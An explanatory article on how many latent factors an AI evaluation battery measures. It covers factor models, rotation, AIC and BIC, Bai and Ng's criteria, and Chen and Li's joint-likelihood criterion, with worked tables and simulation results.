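# Counting the dimensions an AI evaluation battery measures: information criteria for the number of latent factors

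## Score tables, latent factors and what "number of dimensions" means

An evaluation battery is a collection of tests given to many AI models. Large batteries hold dozens of benchmarks (published test sets with a scoring rule) or thousands of single questions. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so a battery of 100 tests may measure far fewer than 100 separate things. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few unobserved quantities behind many correlated scores, to 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. One quantity accounted for 75% of the variation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that the six scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, behave like roughly two separate measurements.

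The number of dimensions affects how well an average summarises a model's results. An average loses little information if the battery measures one thing, but if it measures two, models with the same average can have opposite strengths. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 textbook by Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo, gives the example of one model that reasons well but recalls facts badly and another with the reverse profile.

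A battery may test capability, which is what a model can do, or propensity, which is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, includes benchmarks of both kinds. WMDP tests capability with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards. HarmBench mostly tests propensity, using prompts designed to elicit harmful output.

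### The score table

Evaluators can arrange the results of either kind of test in a table with one row per model and one column per test. The table below shows invented scores, in percent.

| | Algebra | Geometry | History | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74 | 57 | 88 | – |
| Model B | 72 | – | 74 | 47 |
| Model C | 60 | 50 | 70 | 45 |
| Model D | – | 44 | 66 | 43 |
| Model E | 46 | 43 | – | 36 |

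N is the number of models, J is the number of tests and n is the number of filled cells. In this table, N = 5, J = 4 and n = 16, so the fill rate, n/(NJ), is 80%.

The columns above are whole benchmarks. An evaluator could instead give each item (a single question or prompt) its own column, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. These tables can be wide. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab lists 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and 134 by 500 for SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI systems to fix real software bugs. Each row in the SWE-bench Verified table is a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, so differences between rows partly reflect the scaffold. Item tables also commonly have missing entries. The table for LiveCodeBench, a programming test that grows over time, is 88.8% full because older models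 were tested on only the first 713 or 880 of its 1,055 problems.

### The factor model

A latent factor is an unobserved quantity on which models differ and which moves their scores on several tests. The factor model gives each model i a list of K such quantities, F_i. It gives each test j an intercept d_j, which sets how easy the test is, and a list of K loadings, A_j, which say how strongly the test's scores depend on each factor. These combine into one number per cell:

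m_ij = d_j + A_j·F_i = d_j + a_j1 f_i1 + … + a_jK f_iK

In *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*, Chen and Li (2020) describe a family of models that all use this expression but differ in how they turn m_ij into a score.

The linear form, in which the score is m_ij plus random error, is the usual choice for benchmark averages. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it for a whole row as x = Lf + e, where L is the loadings and e is the error.

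The linear form makes little sense for right-or-wrong items because it can predict a probability above one. The logistic form sets the probability of a right answer to e^m / (1 + e^m), where m is the cell's m_ij. For example, if an item has intercept −1 and loadings 1.5 and 0.5, a model at zero on both factors has m = −1 and answers correctly 27% of the time. Raising only the model's first factor by one unit increases the probability to 62%, while raising only the second by one unit increases it to 38%. Psychologists call models of this type item response theory models. The simplest, the Rasch model, has a single factor and gives every item a loading of one.

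Both forms also assume that the factors account for all the correlation between scores, so once the factors are fixed, knowing one score does not help predict another.

### Rank and singular values

Two factors generated the invented table, with no random error at all. These are the tests' parameters:

| Test | Intercept | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 60 | 8 | 2 |
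| Geometry | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| History | 70 | 8 | −2 |
| Geography | 45 | 4 | −1 |

The models' factor values are (2, −1) for A, (1, 2) for B, (0, 0) for C, (−1, −2) for D and (−2, 1) for E. Model B's algebra score is thus 60 + 8×1 + 2×2 = 72, and its missing geometry score is 50 + 4×1 + 1×2 = 56. Factor 1 raises scores on every test and looks like general ability. Factor 2 raises mathematics scores and lowers factual recall scores.

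Filling the gaps this way and then subtracting each test's average from its column (centring) turns model A's row into (14, 7, 18, 9) and model B's into (12, 6, 4, 2). Model C's row is all zeros, and the rows of D and E are those of B and A with the signs reversed. Every row is a weighted sum of two patterns, (8, 4, 8, 4) and (2, 1, −2, −1), with the model's factor values as the weights. The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns needed to build all its rows this way, so the centred table has rank 2, the number of factors. Chen and Li keep the intercepts, which add one more pattern, so in their theorems a table of m_ij with K factors has rank K + 1.

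A table's rank is the number of patterns in it, and its singular values measure how large each pattern is. A singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns at right angles to one another, ordered from largest to smallest. The square of each singular value is the amount that pattern contributes to the table's sum of squares. The centred table has singular values of 40, 10, 0 and 0. The squares of the first two are 1,600 and 100, so the second factor is real but accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

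In real scores, random error makes every singular value positive, so the hard part is telling a small factor from noise. An information criterion does this by adding a penalty for each extra factor. Sha and Zhao instead use the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. For the invented table it is 1.12, because it weights patterns by size and the second pattern is small. Sha and Zhao call it a screening statistic, not a literal factor count.

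Under the logistic form, the table of probabilities can have a higher rank than the number of factors. Consider two models and two items with one factor, zero intercepts and values of m equal to (1, 2) for one model and (2, 4) for the other. The second row is twice the first, so the table of m has rank 1. The corresponding probabilities of a right answer are (0.73, 0.88) and (0.88, 0.98). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the table of probabilities has rank 2. Chen and Li conclude that methods made for linear models do not work well on this kind of data.

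### Rotation: the number is fixed, the factors are not

We can also describe the same five models using two specific abilities, "maths" and "recall", instead of a general ability and a contrast. The maths factor is four times factor 1 plus factor 2, and the recall factor is four times factor 1 minus factor 2. Algebra is then 60 plus twice maths, geometry is 50 plus maths, history is 70 plus twice recall, and geography is 45 plus recall. These formulas give exactly the same scores as before, so no amount of data on these tests could favour either description.

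This holds for any factor model. Multiplying every A_j by the transpose of an invertible K-by-K matrix and every F_i by the inverse of that matrix leaves the product A_j·F_i unchanged. Statisticians call this a rotation. Chen and Li therefore prove their error bounds for the m_ij, which the data can determine, and not for the factors. Rotation doesn't change the number of factors, because it doesn't change the rank of the centred table. That table needs two factors under any rotation, and a third would add nothing.

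Analysts choose a rotation to make the loadings easier to interpret. Varimax, a common method, keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each loading towards either a large value or zero. Oblique methods let the factors correlate. Chen and Li applied their criterion to 824 women's answers to 79 yes-or-no questions from Eysenck's personality questionnaire, and it selected three factors. After an oblique rotation, these corresponded to the three traits the questionnaire was designed to measure: extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism. An analyst who already has a theory can instead fix certain loadings at zero in advance, which Kearns describes as the confirmatory version of the model. Analysts use the exploratory version, where all loadings are free, to count factors.

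Correlated factors still count separately. Across the five invented models, maths and recall correlate at 0.88, but reproducing the table still takes both factors. They would merge only if the correlation were exactly 1 or −1, though as it nears either value, the smaller singular value shrinks and the second factor becomes harder to distinguish from noise. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) selected four latent skills for real models and let them correlate across model families. The skill tied to BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, correlated above 0.5 with the one tied to MATH, a set of competition problems. Earlier work on the same kind of data used principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction, so it could not have shown this correlation.

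### Factors describe how a set of models differs

Suppose all five invented models read English perfectly, and all four tests require it. Reading then adds the same amount to every model's score on a given test. The intercepts absorb that amount, and centring removes it. Factor analysis therefore won't find reading ability, however much the tests depend on it, because a factor is a direction in which the models in the table differ. Factor scores have the same limit. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which looks for factors in how models behave, a score gives a model's standing relative to the other models in the sample.

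Removing rows can remove factors. If only models A, C and E are kept, maths and recall scores rise and fall together, and a single factor reproduces the table exactly. Removing columns has a similar effect, since algebra and geometry alone need only one factor. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, give a classroom example of how the number of factors depends on who takes the test. A mathematics test with story problems, written at a fourth-grade reading level, can separate fourth graders by reading as well as by mathematics. Fifth graders who all read well enough will differ on it mainly in mathematics.

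The same thing happens with AI models. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, correlate at +0.50 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a curated subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to model size. How much each column covers also matters. On a leaderboard that tests whether models call software functions correctly, the second-largest component accounted for 26% of the variation when each column was a category of questions, but 5% when each was a single question.

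Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, the set of models changes quickly, and size affects nearly every score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, treats a failed test for a single dimension as a result about that combination of items and models. The same items might pass with a different set of models. A claim that a battery has three dimensions is likewise best read as applying only to the items and models tested.

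### Three questions that share one number

People who ask for "the number of factors" may want to know how many factors generated the data, how many they need to predict missing scores, or how many are worth naming. These numbers can differ for the same table. In *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) advise researchers to decide on their goal before choosing a method. They distinguish the goal of finding the approximately correct number of factors from that of finding the number most likely to replicate.

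Proofs that a criterion finds the true K are about the number of factors that generated the data, and they assume that such a number exists. For the invented table, it is 2. Real scores may depend on a few large factors and many tiny ones, in which case some of the factors can't be detected. In the simulations for *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, Owen and Wang (2015) deliberately included factors too small to detect even in very large tables.

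They also included factors that are large enough to detect but too small to improve the estimate of the underlying scores. With such factors, the number that predicts best can differ from the number that produced the scores. In the invented table, factor 2 never moves a score by more than four points. If each score had also carried a random error of five or ten points, an analyst with 16 filled cells might well predict the other four better with one factor than with two, even though two factors produced the scores. This is because a badly estimated second factor adds error of its own.

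Naming a factor requires more evidence than either count provides. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted a factor model to 5,055 language models' answers to 858 items. After a varimax rotation, it named one factor "quantitative reasoning" because the questions from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, loaded on it most strongly. That is a sensible reading of the loadings, but it depends on the chosen rotation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* adopts the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's stricter standard, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

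A large, stable factor can fail that standard. When Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model to Open LLM Leaderboard results, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size, which is not an ability and can be looked up for any open model. Correlated scores may also have no common cause. In the network models that Stanford AIMS Lab presents alongside factor models, scores correlate because skills reinforce one another directly.

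## How an information criterion chooses the number of factors

An information criterion compares models with different numbers of factors, K, by adding each model's deviance, which measures how poorly it fits the scores, to a penalty that grows with K. The analyst keeps the K with the lowest total. The common criteria differ mainly in the penalty, and the differences are large enough to change which K the analyst chooses.

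Deviance is minus twice the log-likelihood, and the likelihood is the probability that a fitted factor model assigns to the scores in the table. For right-or-wrong items, the deviance is a sum over the table's cells. If the factor model gives an AI model a 62% chance of answering an item correctly, a right answer adds −2 ln 0.62 = 0.96 to the deviance and a wrong one adds −2 ln 0.38 = 1.94. If it gave every AI model a 50% chance on every item, each cell would add 1.39.

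### More factors always fit at least as well

A model with K + 1 factors can reproduce any fit of a model with K factors if every loading on the extra factor is set to zero, so its best fit is never worse. In real data it is almost always better, because the extra loadings and factor values can adjust to random error. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, pointed out that choosing by likelihood alone invariably leads to the largest model available.

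Chen and Li fitted models with one to five factors to the 824 women's answers to Eysenck's questionnaire. The deviance fell with each added factor, from 63,263 to 57,683, 53,883, 51,225 and 48,812, so deviance alone does not show how many factors to keep. The typical probability that the model assigned to a woman's actual answer rose from 62% with one factor to 69% with five.

### AIC and BIC

The two best-known criteria add a fixed amount for every free parameter:

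AIC = D + 2p

BIC = D + p ln S

D is the deviance at the best fit, p is the number of free parameters and S is the number of independent observations. (Most textbooks write n for S, but n here is the number of filled cells.) AIC is the Akaike information criterion, and BIC is Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion. AIC adds a penalty of 2 per parameter and BIC adds ln S, so BIC has the heavier penalty when there are eight or more observations. With 824 observations, BIC adds 6.71 per parameter.

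The logarithm comes from a Bayesian argument. Suppose an analyst gives each candidate a prior probability, puts a prior distribution on its parameters, and looks for the most probable candidate given the data. The answer depends on each candidate's likelihood averaged over its parameter values. As the number of observations S grows, the likelihood concentrates around its peak, whose width shrinks like 1/√S in each of the p directions, so the average is roughly the maximum likelihood times S^(−p/2). Taking minus twice the logarithm gives D + p ln S. The terms this approximation omits stay bounded as S grows, so the analyst does not need to know the priors exactly. Schwarz proved this for independent observations and a fixed set of candidates, each with a fixed number of parameters.

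Psychologists routinely use these criteria. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual practice in *An efficient adaptive dimension selection algorithm for multidimensional probit graded response models*: researchers fit models with several values of K and compare them by AIC, BIC or cross-validation, which can take a lot of computing.

### Are the factor values parameters?

To use either formula, the analyst has to count parameters. The tests' intercepts and loadings are clearly parameters, but there are two ways to treat the models' factor values.

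To compute the marginal likelihood, we assume that the factor values come from a known distribution, usually a normal one, and average the probability of each model's row of scores over it. The factor values then aren't parameters, so the parameter count doesn't depend on the number of models. It is J(K + 1) − K(K − 1)/2, where the subtraction allows for rotation.

The joint likelihood treats every factor value as a parameter to estimate, like a loading. It does not average over factor values, but each new model in the table adds K parameters.

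The joint and marginal deviances can differ greatly even for a single answer. Suppose a model correctly answers an item with intercept 0 and loading 1. The joint approach uses the factor value that makes this answer most likely, which is the highest value allowed. At a value of 3, the probability of a correct answer is 95% and the deviance is 0.10. The marginal approach averages the probability over low and high factor values, which gives 50% and a deviance of 1.39.

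Chen and Li use the joint likelihood because the averaging becomes slow when the table is large and K is more than a few. On a grid of ten values per factor, three factors require 1,000 evaluations for every row and six require a million. The joint likelihood also needs no assumption about how factor values are distributed, which is convenient for AI models because Kearns doubts that they form a population at all. However, each factor value is estimated from a single row of scores, so the estimates are accurate only when the table has many columns as well as many rows.

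### BIC with a fixed number of tests

Researchers used BIC to count factors for decades without a full justification. Schwarz's argument for BIC relies on the likelihood having a single well-shaped peak, and a factor model with too many factors doesn't have one. For example, if an extra factor loads on only one test, the data can't distinguish its contribution from that test's random error. Many ways of dividing the variation between the two fit equally well, so the likelihood has a ridge instead of a single peak.

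Nguyen and Hirose (2026), in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, avoid this problem by working with the covariances between tests, which the data can determine, instead of the loadings. They prove that BIC is strongly consistent in exploratory factor analysis, meaning that, with probability one, it selects the right number of factors at every sample size beyond some point. They use the marginal likelihood for the linear form.

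The result depends on how fast three quantities grow with S. Using too few factors raises the deviance in proportion to S. Using too many lowers it by at most a multiple of ln ln S, which grows very slowly (it is 2.6 for a million observations). BIC's penalty for going from K factors to K + 1 is (J − K) ln S, which grows faster than ln ln S but slower than S. AIC's penalty doesn't grow with S, so the proof doesn't cover it, but Nguyen and Hirose don't prove that AIC selects too many factors either. They describe AIC as designed for good prediction, which is a different goal from finding the number of factors.

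The theorem also covers several variants of BIC that replace ln S with a similar term. The consistent AIC uses ln S + 1, Haughton's version uses ln(S/2π), and the sample-size adjusted BIC uses ln((S + 2)/24). These terms all grow at the same rate, but at 824 observations they add 7.71, 4.88 and 3.54 per parameter, so the criteria can easily select different numbers of factors on real data.

If none of the candidates is exactly right, BIC settles on the smallest number of factors that gives the best normal approximation to the data, provided that all the equally good candidates produce the same covariances.

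The theorem assumes that the number of tests stays fixed while the number of observations grows, and that every cell of the table is filled. Nguyen and Hirose state that it doesn't address missing data or tables that grow in both directions. Among AI batteries, a table of 156 models and 10 benchmarks at least has the right shape, with many more models than tests, but the MMLU-Pro table doesn't, because it has only 48 models for 12,257 items.

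### Tables that grow in both directions

In the fixed-size theory, each new observation adds information about the same set of parameters. In a growing score table, each new test adds K + 1 parameters and, under the joint likelihood, each new model adds K. The SWE-bench Verified table has 134 rows and 500 columns, so a three-factor fit has about 2,400 parameters for 67,000 cells. Doubling both the rows and the columns would double the number of parameters.

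Economists met this problem first, in tables of many economic series over many months. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, show why the usual formulas fail for such tables. If the factors were observed and only the loadings had to be estimated, an ordinary BIC based on the number of months would find the right number of factors. When the factors also have to be estimated, that BIC can choose the wrong number, and the penalty has to depend on both the number of series and the number of months.

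Their criteria are for the linear form and a complete table. Let V(K) be the average squared residual, which is what remains per cell after fitting K factors by principal components. (The filled-in invented table has V = 85 with no factors, 5 with one and 0 with two.) With models as rows and tests as columns, the criteria are:

PCp1 = V(K) + K σ̂² · (N + J)/(NJ) · ln(NJ/(N + J))

PCp2 = V(K) + K σ̂² · (N + J)/(NJ) · ln min(N, J)

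PCp3 = V(K) + K σ̂² · ln min(N, J) / min(N, J)

Here σ̂² estimates the variance of the random error, and in practice it is V(K) at the largest K considered. Three related criteria, ICp1 to ICp3, replace V(K) with its logarithm and drop σ̂², so they don't depend on that choice of largest K.

All six select the true number with a probability that tends to one as both sides of the table grow, but they differ in a table of ordinary size. For a 134 by 500 table, the penalties per factor in PCp1, PCp2 and PCp3 are 0.044, 0.046 and 0.037 times σ̂², so PCp3 admits weak factors most easily. Bai and Ng found PCp3 less reliable than the other two when one side of the table was small.

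### JIC, step by step

Right-or-wrong items and missing cells need something more general. The joint-likelihood-based information criterion (JIC) of Chen and Li works as follows:

1. Choose the candidates, for example K = 1 to 5, and a constant C that limits how large the estimates can become.
2. For each K, find the intercepts, loadings and factor values that maximise the joint log-likelihood over the filled cells, keeping √(1 + |F_i|²) ≤ C for every model and √(d_j² + |A_j|²) ≤ C for every test.
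3. Multiply the maximum by −2 to get the deviance.
4. Add the penalty K · max(N, J) · ln(n / max(N, J)).
5. Select the K with the lowest total.

Without the limit C, the likelihood may have no maximum. If a model answers every item correctly, a larger factor value always fits slightly better, so the estimate grows without bound. Chen and Li set C to 5 in their main simulations, which still allows m_ij to range from −25 to 25. They report that the results are not sensitive to C if it is large enough, and advise checking this by refitting with other values.

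The maximisation in step 2 alternates between the rows and columns of the table. It holds the tests' parameters fixed and estimates each model's factor values from its own row. Then it holds the factor values fixed and estimates each test's intercept and loadings from its own column. It repeats this until the likelihood stops rising. The result may not be the highest possible likelihood, but the proof only requires the fit at the true K to be at least as good as the true parameters would give. A good starting point helps, and Chen and Li recommend one based on a singular value decomposition. Fitting all five candidates to a simulated table of 2,000 by 400 took them about 16 minutes.

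The ratio n / max(N, J) in the penalty is the average number of filled cells per row or per column, whichever the table has more of. If there are more tests than models, it is the average number of models scored on each test. For SWE-bench Verified, a complete table would give a penalty of 500 · ln 134 = 2,449 per factor. If half the cells were empty, each test would have 67 scores on average and the penalty would fall to 500 · ln 67 = 2,102.

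The penalty includes the multiplier max(N, J) because an unneeded factor lowers the joint deviance by an amount that grows at that rate. The logarithm makes the penalty grow slightly faster than that amount. Many other penalties would work in theory, but this one is close to the smallest that does, so the criterion can detect fairly weak factors. Chen and Li suggest a larger penalty for analysts who only want strong factors.

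In a complete table, the ratio equals min(N, J), and the penalty becomes K · max(N, J) · ln min(N, J). PCp3 has the same form once it is multiplied by NJ/σ̂². Its first term then becomes the deviance of the linear model, apart from a constant, and its second becomes the JIC penalty. JIC therefore extends Bai and Ng's approach to other kinds of score and to incomplete tables. For continuous scores, JIC needs an error variance, which the analyst can likewise estimate from the largest candidate model.

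To be worth adding, a factor has to lower the deviance per cell by more than the penalty divided by the number of cells. In a complete table this threshold is ln min(N, J) / min(N, J), which depends only on the shorter side. If there are at least as many items as models, the threshold is 0.037 for a table with 134 models and 0.081 for one with 48.

### The Eysenck questionnaire worked through

In the Eysenck data, N = 824 people each answered all J = 79 items. There are more people than items, so the penalty per factor is 824 · ln 79 ≈ 3,600.

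| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint deviance | 63,263 | 57,683 | 53,883 | 51,225 | 48,812 |
| Fall from previous K | – | 5,580 | 3,800 | 2,658 | 2,413 |
| Penalty | 3,600 | 7,201 | 10,801 | 14,402 | 18,002 |
| JIC | 66,864 | 64,884 | 64,684 | 65,627 | 66,814 |

JIC is lowest at K = 3. Each added factor increases the penalty by 3,600, so it lowers JIC only if it reduces the deviance by more than that. The second and third factors do, but the fourth and fifth do not.

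Each of the three factors has a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.88 with the total score for the trait it matches. But the criterion only narrowly favors including the third factor, which lowers the deviance by 200 more than the penalty. With a penalty 6% larger, the criterion would have selected two factors, and Chen and Li found that the two-factor model mostly misses psychoticism. The four-factor model adds what they call a minor factor about impulsive decisions, based mainly on four questions, such as whether the person often decides on the spur of the moment.

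They also fitted the same data by marginal likelihood. AIC then selected four factors and BIC selected three. Subtracting the penalties from the published totals gives the marginal deviances:

| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal deviance | 65,988 | 62,962 | 61,316 | 60,954 | 60,822 |
| Fall from previous K | – | 3,026 | 1,646 | 362 | 132 |
| AIC penalty for the added factor | – | 156 | 154 | 152 | 150 |
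| BIC penalty for the added factor | – | 524 | 517 | 510 | 504 |

The fourth factor lowers the marginal deviance by 362, which is enough to justify adding it under AIC but not under BIC. It lowers the joint deviance by 2,658, over seven times as much, because the joint fit also adjusts 824 new factor values to fit the answers.

JIC and the marginal BIC agree on three factors only because each uses a penalty suited to its own likelihood. Swapping the penalties would make both select the wrong number. Adding BIC's penalty of about 510 per factor to the joint deviances would select five factors, the largest number considered, and adding JIC's penalty of 3,600 per factor to the marginal deviances would select one.

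### Several penalties share the name BIC

BIC's penalty is the number of parameters times the logarithm of the sample size. For a table of models by tests, the analyst must choose how to count both. The analyst can count a factor's J loadings as parameters and the models as the sample, its N factor values as parameters and the tests as the sample, or both sets as parameters and every cell as an observation. Bai and Ng compare all three as BIC1, BIC2 and BIC3. The table gives the approximate penalty per factor for two complete score tables.

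| Criterion | Penalty per factor | Eysenck (824 × 79) | SWE-bench Verified (134 × 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC1 | J ln N | 530 | 2,449 |
| BIC2 | N ln J | 3,600 | 833 |
| BIC3 | (N + J) ln(NJ) | 10,008 | 7,045 |
| JIC | max(N, J) · ln min(N, J) | 3,600 | 2,449 |

With the joint deviances from the Eysenck data, BIC1 would select five factors, BIC2 three and BIC3 one. The penalties in BIC1 and BIC2 each match JIC's for one shape of table and are too small for the other. BIC3's penalty is much larger than JIC's for both shapes. In one of Bai and Ng's simulations, with five true factors, 100 series and 40 periods, BIC3 selected 3.05 factors on average, while BIC2 always selected eight, the maximum allowed.

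Item-level AI tables usually have more items (J) than models (N). For such tables, the marginal BIC with N as its sample size adds a penalty of about J ln N per factor, the same as JIC. A BIC that counts every joint parameter adds about three times as much for SWE-bench Verified. A published "BIC" for an item-level table could therefore be close to JIC or far from it.

The criteria can disagree even when their penalties are equal, because their deviances differ. In Chen and Li's approximation linking the two likelihoods, one term raises the marginal deviance above the joint deviance by N · ln(J/2π) per factor, or 2,086 for the Eysenck data. The actual gap in that data widened by 2,154 to 2,725 with each factor, so this term accounts for most of the widening. For SWE-bench Verified, the term is 586, about a quarter of the penalty. If the other terms were negligible, a factor that lowered the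 joint deviance by 2,700 would pass JIC but fail BIC, because it would lower the marginal deviance by only about 2,100. For the 48-by-12,257 MMLU-Pro table, the term is less than 1% of the penalty, so the choice of likelihood may matter much less.

Neither proof covers the marginal BIC for tables of this shape. Nguyen and Hirose hold the number of tests fixed. Chen and Li prove theorems about the joint likelihood and suggest that their results could help others develop marginal criteria for large tables, but they do not prove that any such criterion works.

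## When the criterion is guaranteed to find the right number

Chen and Li prove that JIC is selection consistent, meaning that the probability of choosing the true number of factors tends to one as the table grows. Their proof requires the penalty for one more factor to be larger than the drop in deviance from adding a spurious factor, which only fits random error, and smaller than the drop from adding a real one. The gap between these two drops is wide in a very large table, but it can be narrow or absent in a table the size of many AI batteries.

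### Real and spurious factors

The argument is easiest to follow for the linear form, with a complete table and random errors of variance one. The deviance is then the sum of the squared residuals plus a constant. If the fitted model omits a real factor, that factor's pattern stays in the residuals and raises the deviance by roughly its squared singular value. In the invented table of five models and four tests, the squared singular values were 1,600 and 100, so omitting the second factor would raise the deviance by about 100.

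Chen and Li measure factor strength by σ²_{K*+1}(M*), the smallest nonzero squared singular value of M*, the table of true m_ij values. Here K* is the true number of factors, and the extra 1 allows for the intercepts. A squared singular value is a sum over all the cells, so it grows with the size of the table. If a factor affects every test, doubling both the number of models and the number of tests roughly quadruples its squared singular value.

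A spurious factor also lowers the deviance, but it adds only N + J parameters to fit a table of NJ cells, so the reduction is of order max(N, J). Doubling both N and J only doubles this reduction.

Let u be the penalty for one more factor. The criterion finds the right number in large tables if

max(N, J) ≪ u ≪ σ²_{K*+1}(M*)

where ≪ means that the left side divided by the right side tends to zero as the table grows. If u is too small, spurious factors lower the total and the criterion over-selects. If u is too large, even real factors fail to lower it and the criterion under-selects.

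### The theorems

Theorem 1 concerns the accuracy of the fitted table. Let n* be the expected number of filled cells and K_max the largest number of factors the analyst tries. If

n*/(ln n*)² ≥ min(N, J) · ln(N + J)

then, with probability at least 1 − 1/n* − 2/(N + J), every fit with between K* and K_max factors satisfies

root-mean-square error in m_ij ≤ κ √(K_max · max(N, J)/n*)

The constant κ depends on the limit C, the type of score and how uneven the coverage is, but not on the size of the table. Quadrupling the ratio n*/max(N, J) halves the bound. Chen and Li also prove that no other method can improve on this rate, because for any method, some table within the limits produces an error of at least this order with probability at least one half.

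Theorem 3 concerns the number of factors. Suppose that C and K* stay bounded as N and J grow, and that every cell's chance of holding a score stays above some fixed positive number. If u also satisfies the double inequality above, then

Pr(K̂ = K*) → 1

where K̂ is the number the criterion selects. JIC's penalty per factor, max(N, J) · ln(n/max(N, J)), meets the first half of the inequality because of its logarithm. The second half is a demand on the data: the factor strength has to outgrow max(N, J) · ln min(N, J).

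Theorem 4 relaxes these assumptions. The number of factors may grow, the chance that a cell holds a score may shrink towards zero and differ between cells, and u may depend on which cells happen to be filled, as it does in JIC. Let p_min be the smallest chance for any cell and p_max the largest average chance in any row or column. The requirements become

u ≪ p_min · σ²_{K+1}(M*) for each K up to K*

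u ≫ (p_max/p_min) · max(N, J) for each larger K

To exclude the first superfluous factor, the penalty must be K* + 1 times as large as the second line requires. The factor strength must also grow faster than K* · max(N, J) · p_max/p_min². Sparse or uneven coverage therefore narrows the range of penalties that work, because it weakens real factors and makes spurious ones harder to exclude.

The proof derives both halves from one inequality. Let D be the distance between a fitted table and the true one, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences in m_ij. The fitted table's log-likelihood exceeds the true table's by at most

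aD − bD²

The term aD limits how much the fit can improve by matching random errors. Its coefficient a is proportional to the largest singular value of the errors, which is of order √max(N, J). The term bD² is the loss of fit from moving away from the truth, and b depends on the coverage and on how sharply the likelihood responds to m_ij.

When the model has too many factors, the whole expression is at most a²/4b, which is of order max(N, J), so spurious factors cannot lower the deviance by more than that order. When the model has too few factors, D cannot be small, because D² is at least the sum of the true table's squared singular values that K factors leave out. If those values are large enough, bD² outweighs aD, and the deviance is higher by an amount proportional to that sum.

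The theorems give rates of growth but no usable sizes. For right-or-wrong items, b depends on the smallest value of P(1 − P) that the limit C allows, where P is the probability of a right answer. With C = 5, this smallest value is about 10⁻¹¹. Chen and Li write out most of the constants in their Theorem 2, and with these the error bound for a complete 100 by 100 table exceeds ten billion. The numerical bound is useless because two tables within the limits can't differ by more than 50 in any cell.

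Others have since extended the theory. *Information Criterion-Based Rank Estimation Methods for Factor Analysis* (2024) covers a family of criteria and proves that conditions on the gap between signal and noise are necessary as well as sufficient for selection consistency. *A Latent Variable Approach to Learning High-dimensional Multivariate longitudinal Data* (2024) extends the criterion of Chen and Li to repeated measurements with missing entries, the form a score table would take if evaluators tested the same systems on several dates.

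### What a score table has to satisfy

The guarantee for JIC depends on these conditions:

- Both N and J grow. A battery that keeps the same 10 tests while new models arrive is outside the theory, however many models it covers.
- The true factor values, intercepts and loadings stay within the limit C. An item that every strong model answers correctly with certainty would need an infinite m_ij.
- Every factor is strong enough, in the sense of the double inequality.
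- Scores are independent of one another once the factors and the tests' parameters are fixed. Overlapping tests and closely related models can violate this.
- Every part of the table has adequate coverage, and whether a cell is filled does not depend on the score it would hold, given the same parameters.
- The true K is among the candidates, and the analyst uses the right form for the scores, such as the logistic form for right-or-wrong items. Chen and Li expect similar results for other forms but do not prove them.

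Missing data can cause a method to miss a factor even when the table is large. Zeng, Zeng and Zhu (2026), in *Missingness-Adaptive Factor Identification in High-Dimensional Data*, simulated 250 variables and 1,000 observations with three factors. Their method, which is not an information criterion, missed the third factor in 3% of runs with complete data. When half the variables had 40% of their values observed and the other half had 90%, it missed that factor in 99% of runs.

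### The simulations

Chen and Li tested JIC on simulated right-or-wrong answers generated from three factors, using it to choose a number of factors from one to five. They used 100, 200, 300 or 400 items, with either as many respondents as items or five times as many. The three factors were equally strong in some settings, and in others the third varied over a range 40% as wide. The table of answers was complete, half empty at random, or had gaps that depended on the first factor. They ran each of the 48 combinations 100 times.

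When N = J, JIC never selected too few factors, but it often selected too many in the smaller tables. With N = J = 100 and equally strong factors, it selected too many in 47 of 100 runs with complete data and in all 100 with half the cells missing. With N = J = 200, it selected the right number in every run with complete data but too many in 94 runs with half the cells missing. With N = J of 300 or more, it selected the right number in every run.

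When N = 5J, JIC never selected too many factors, but it sometimes missed the weaker third factor. With 500 respondents and 100 items, it missed that factor in 10 runs with complete data and in 98 with half the cells missing. With half the cells still missing, it missed the factor in 3 runs with 1,000 respondents and 200 items, and in none with larger tables. When all three factors were equally strong, JIC made no errors at this ratio of respondents to items.

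Gaps that depended on the first factor gave much the same results as random gaps. For example, with N = J = 200 and equal strengths, JIC over-selected in 90 runs, compared with 94 for random gaps.

In simulations, the number of factors was harder to recover when the third factor was weak. To create this condition, Chen and Li halved the ranges of the loadings and factor values, which made the factors' squared singular values one sixteenth as large. With 1,500 respondents, 300 items and half the cells missing, JIC missed the weak factor in 87 runs. With 2,000 respondents and 400 items, it missed the factor in only 2.

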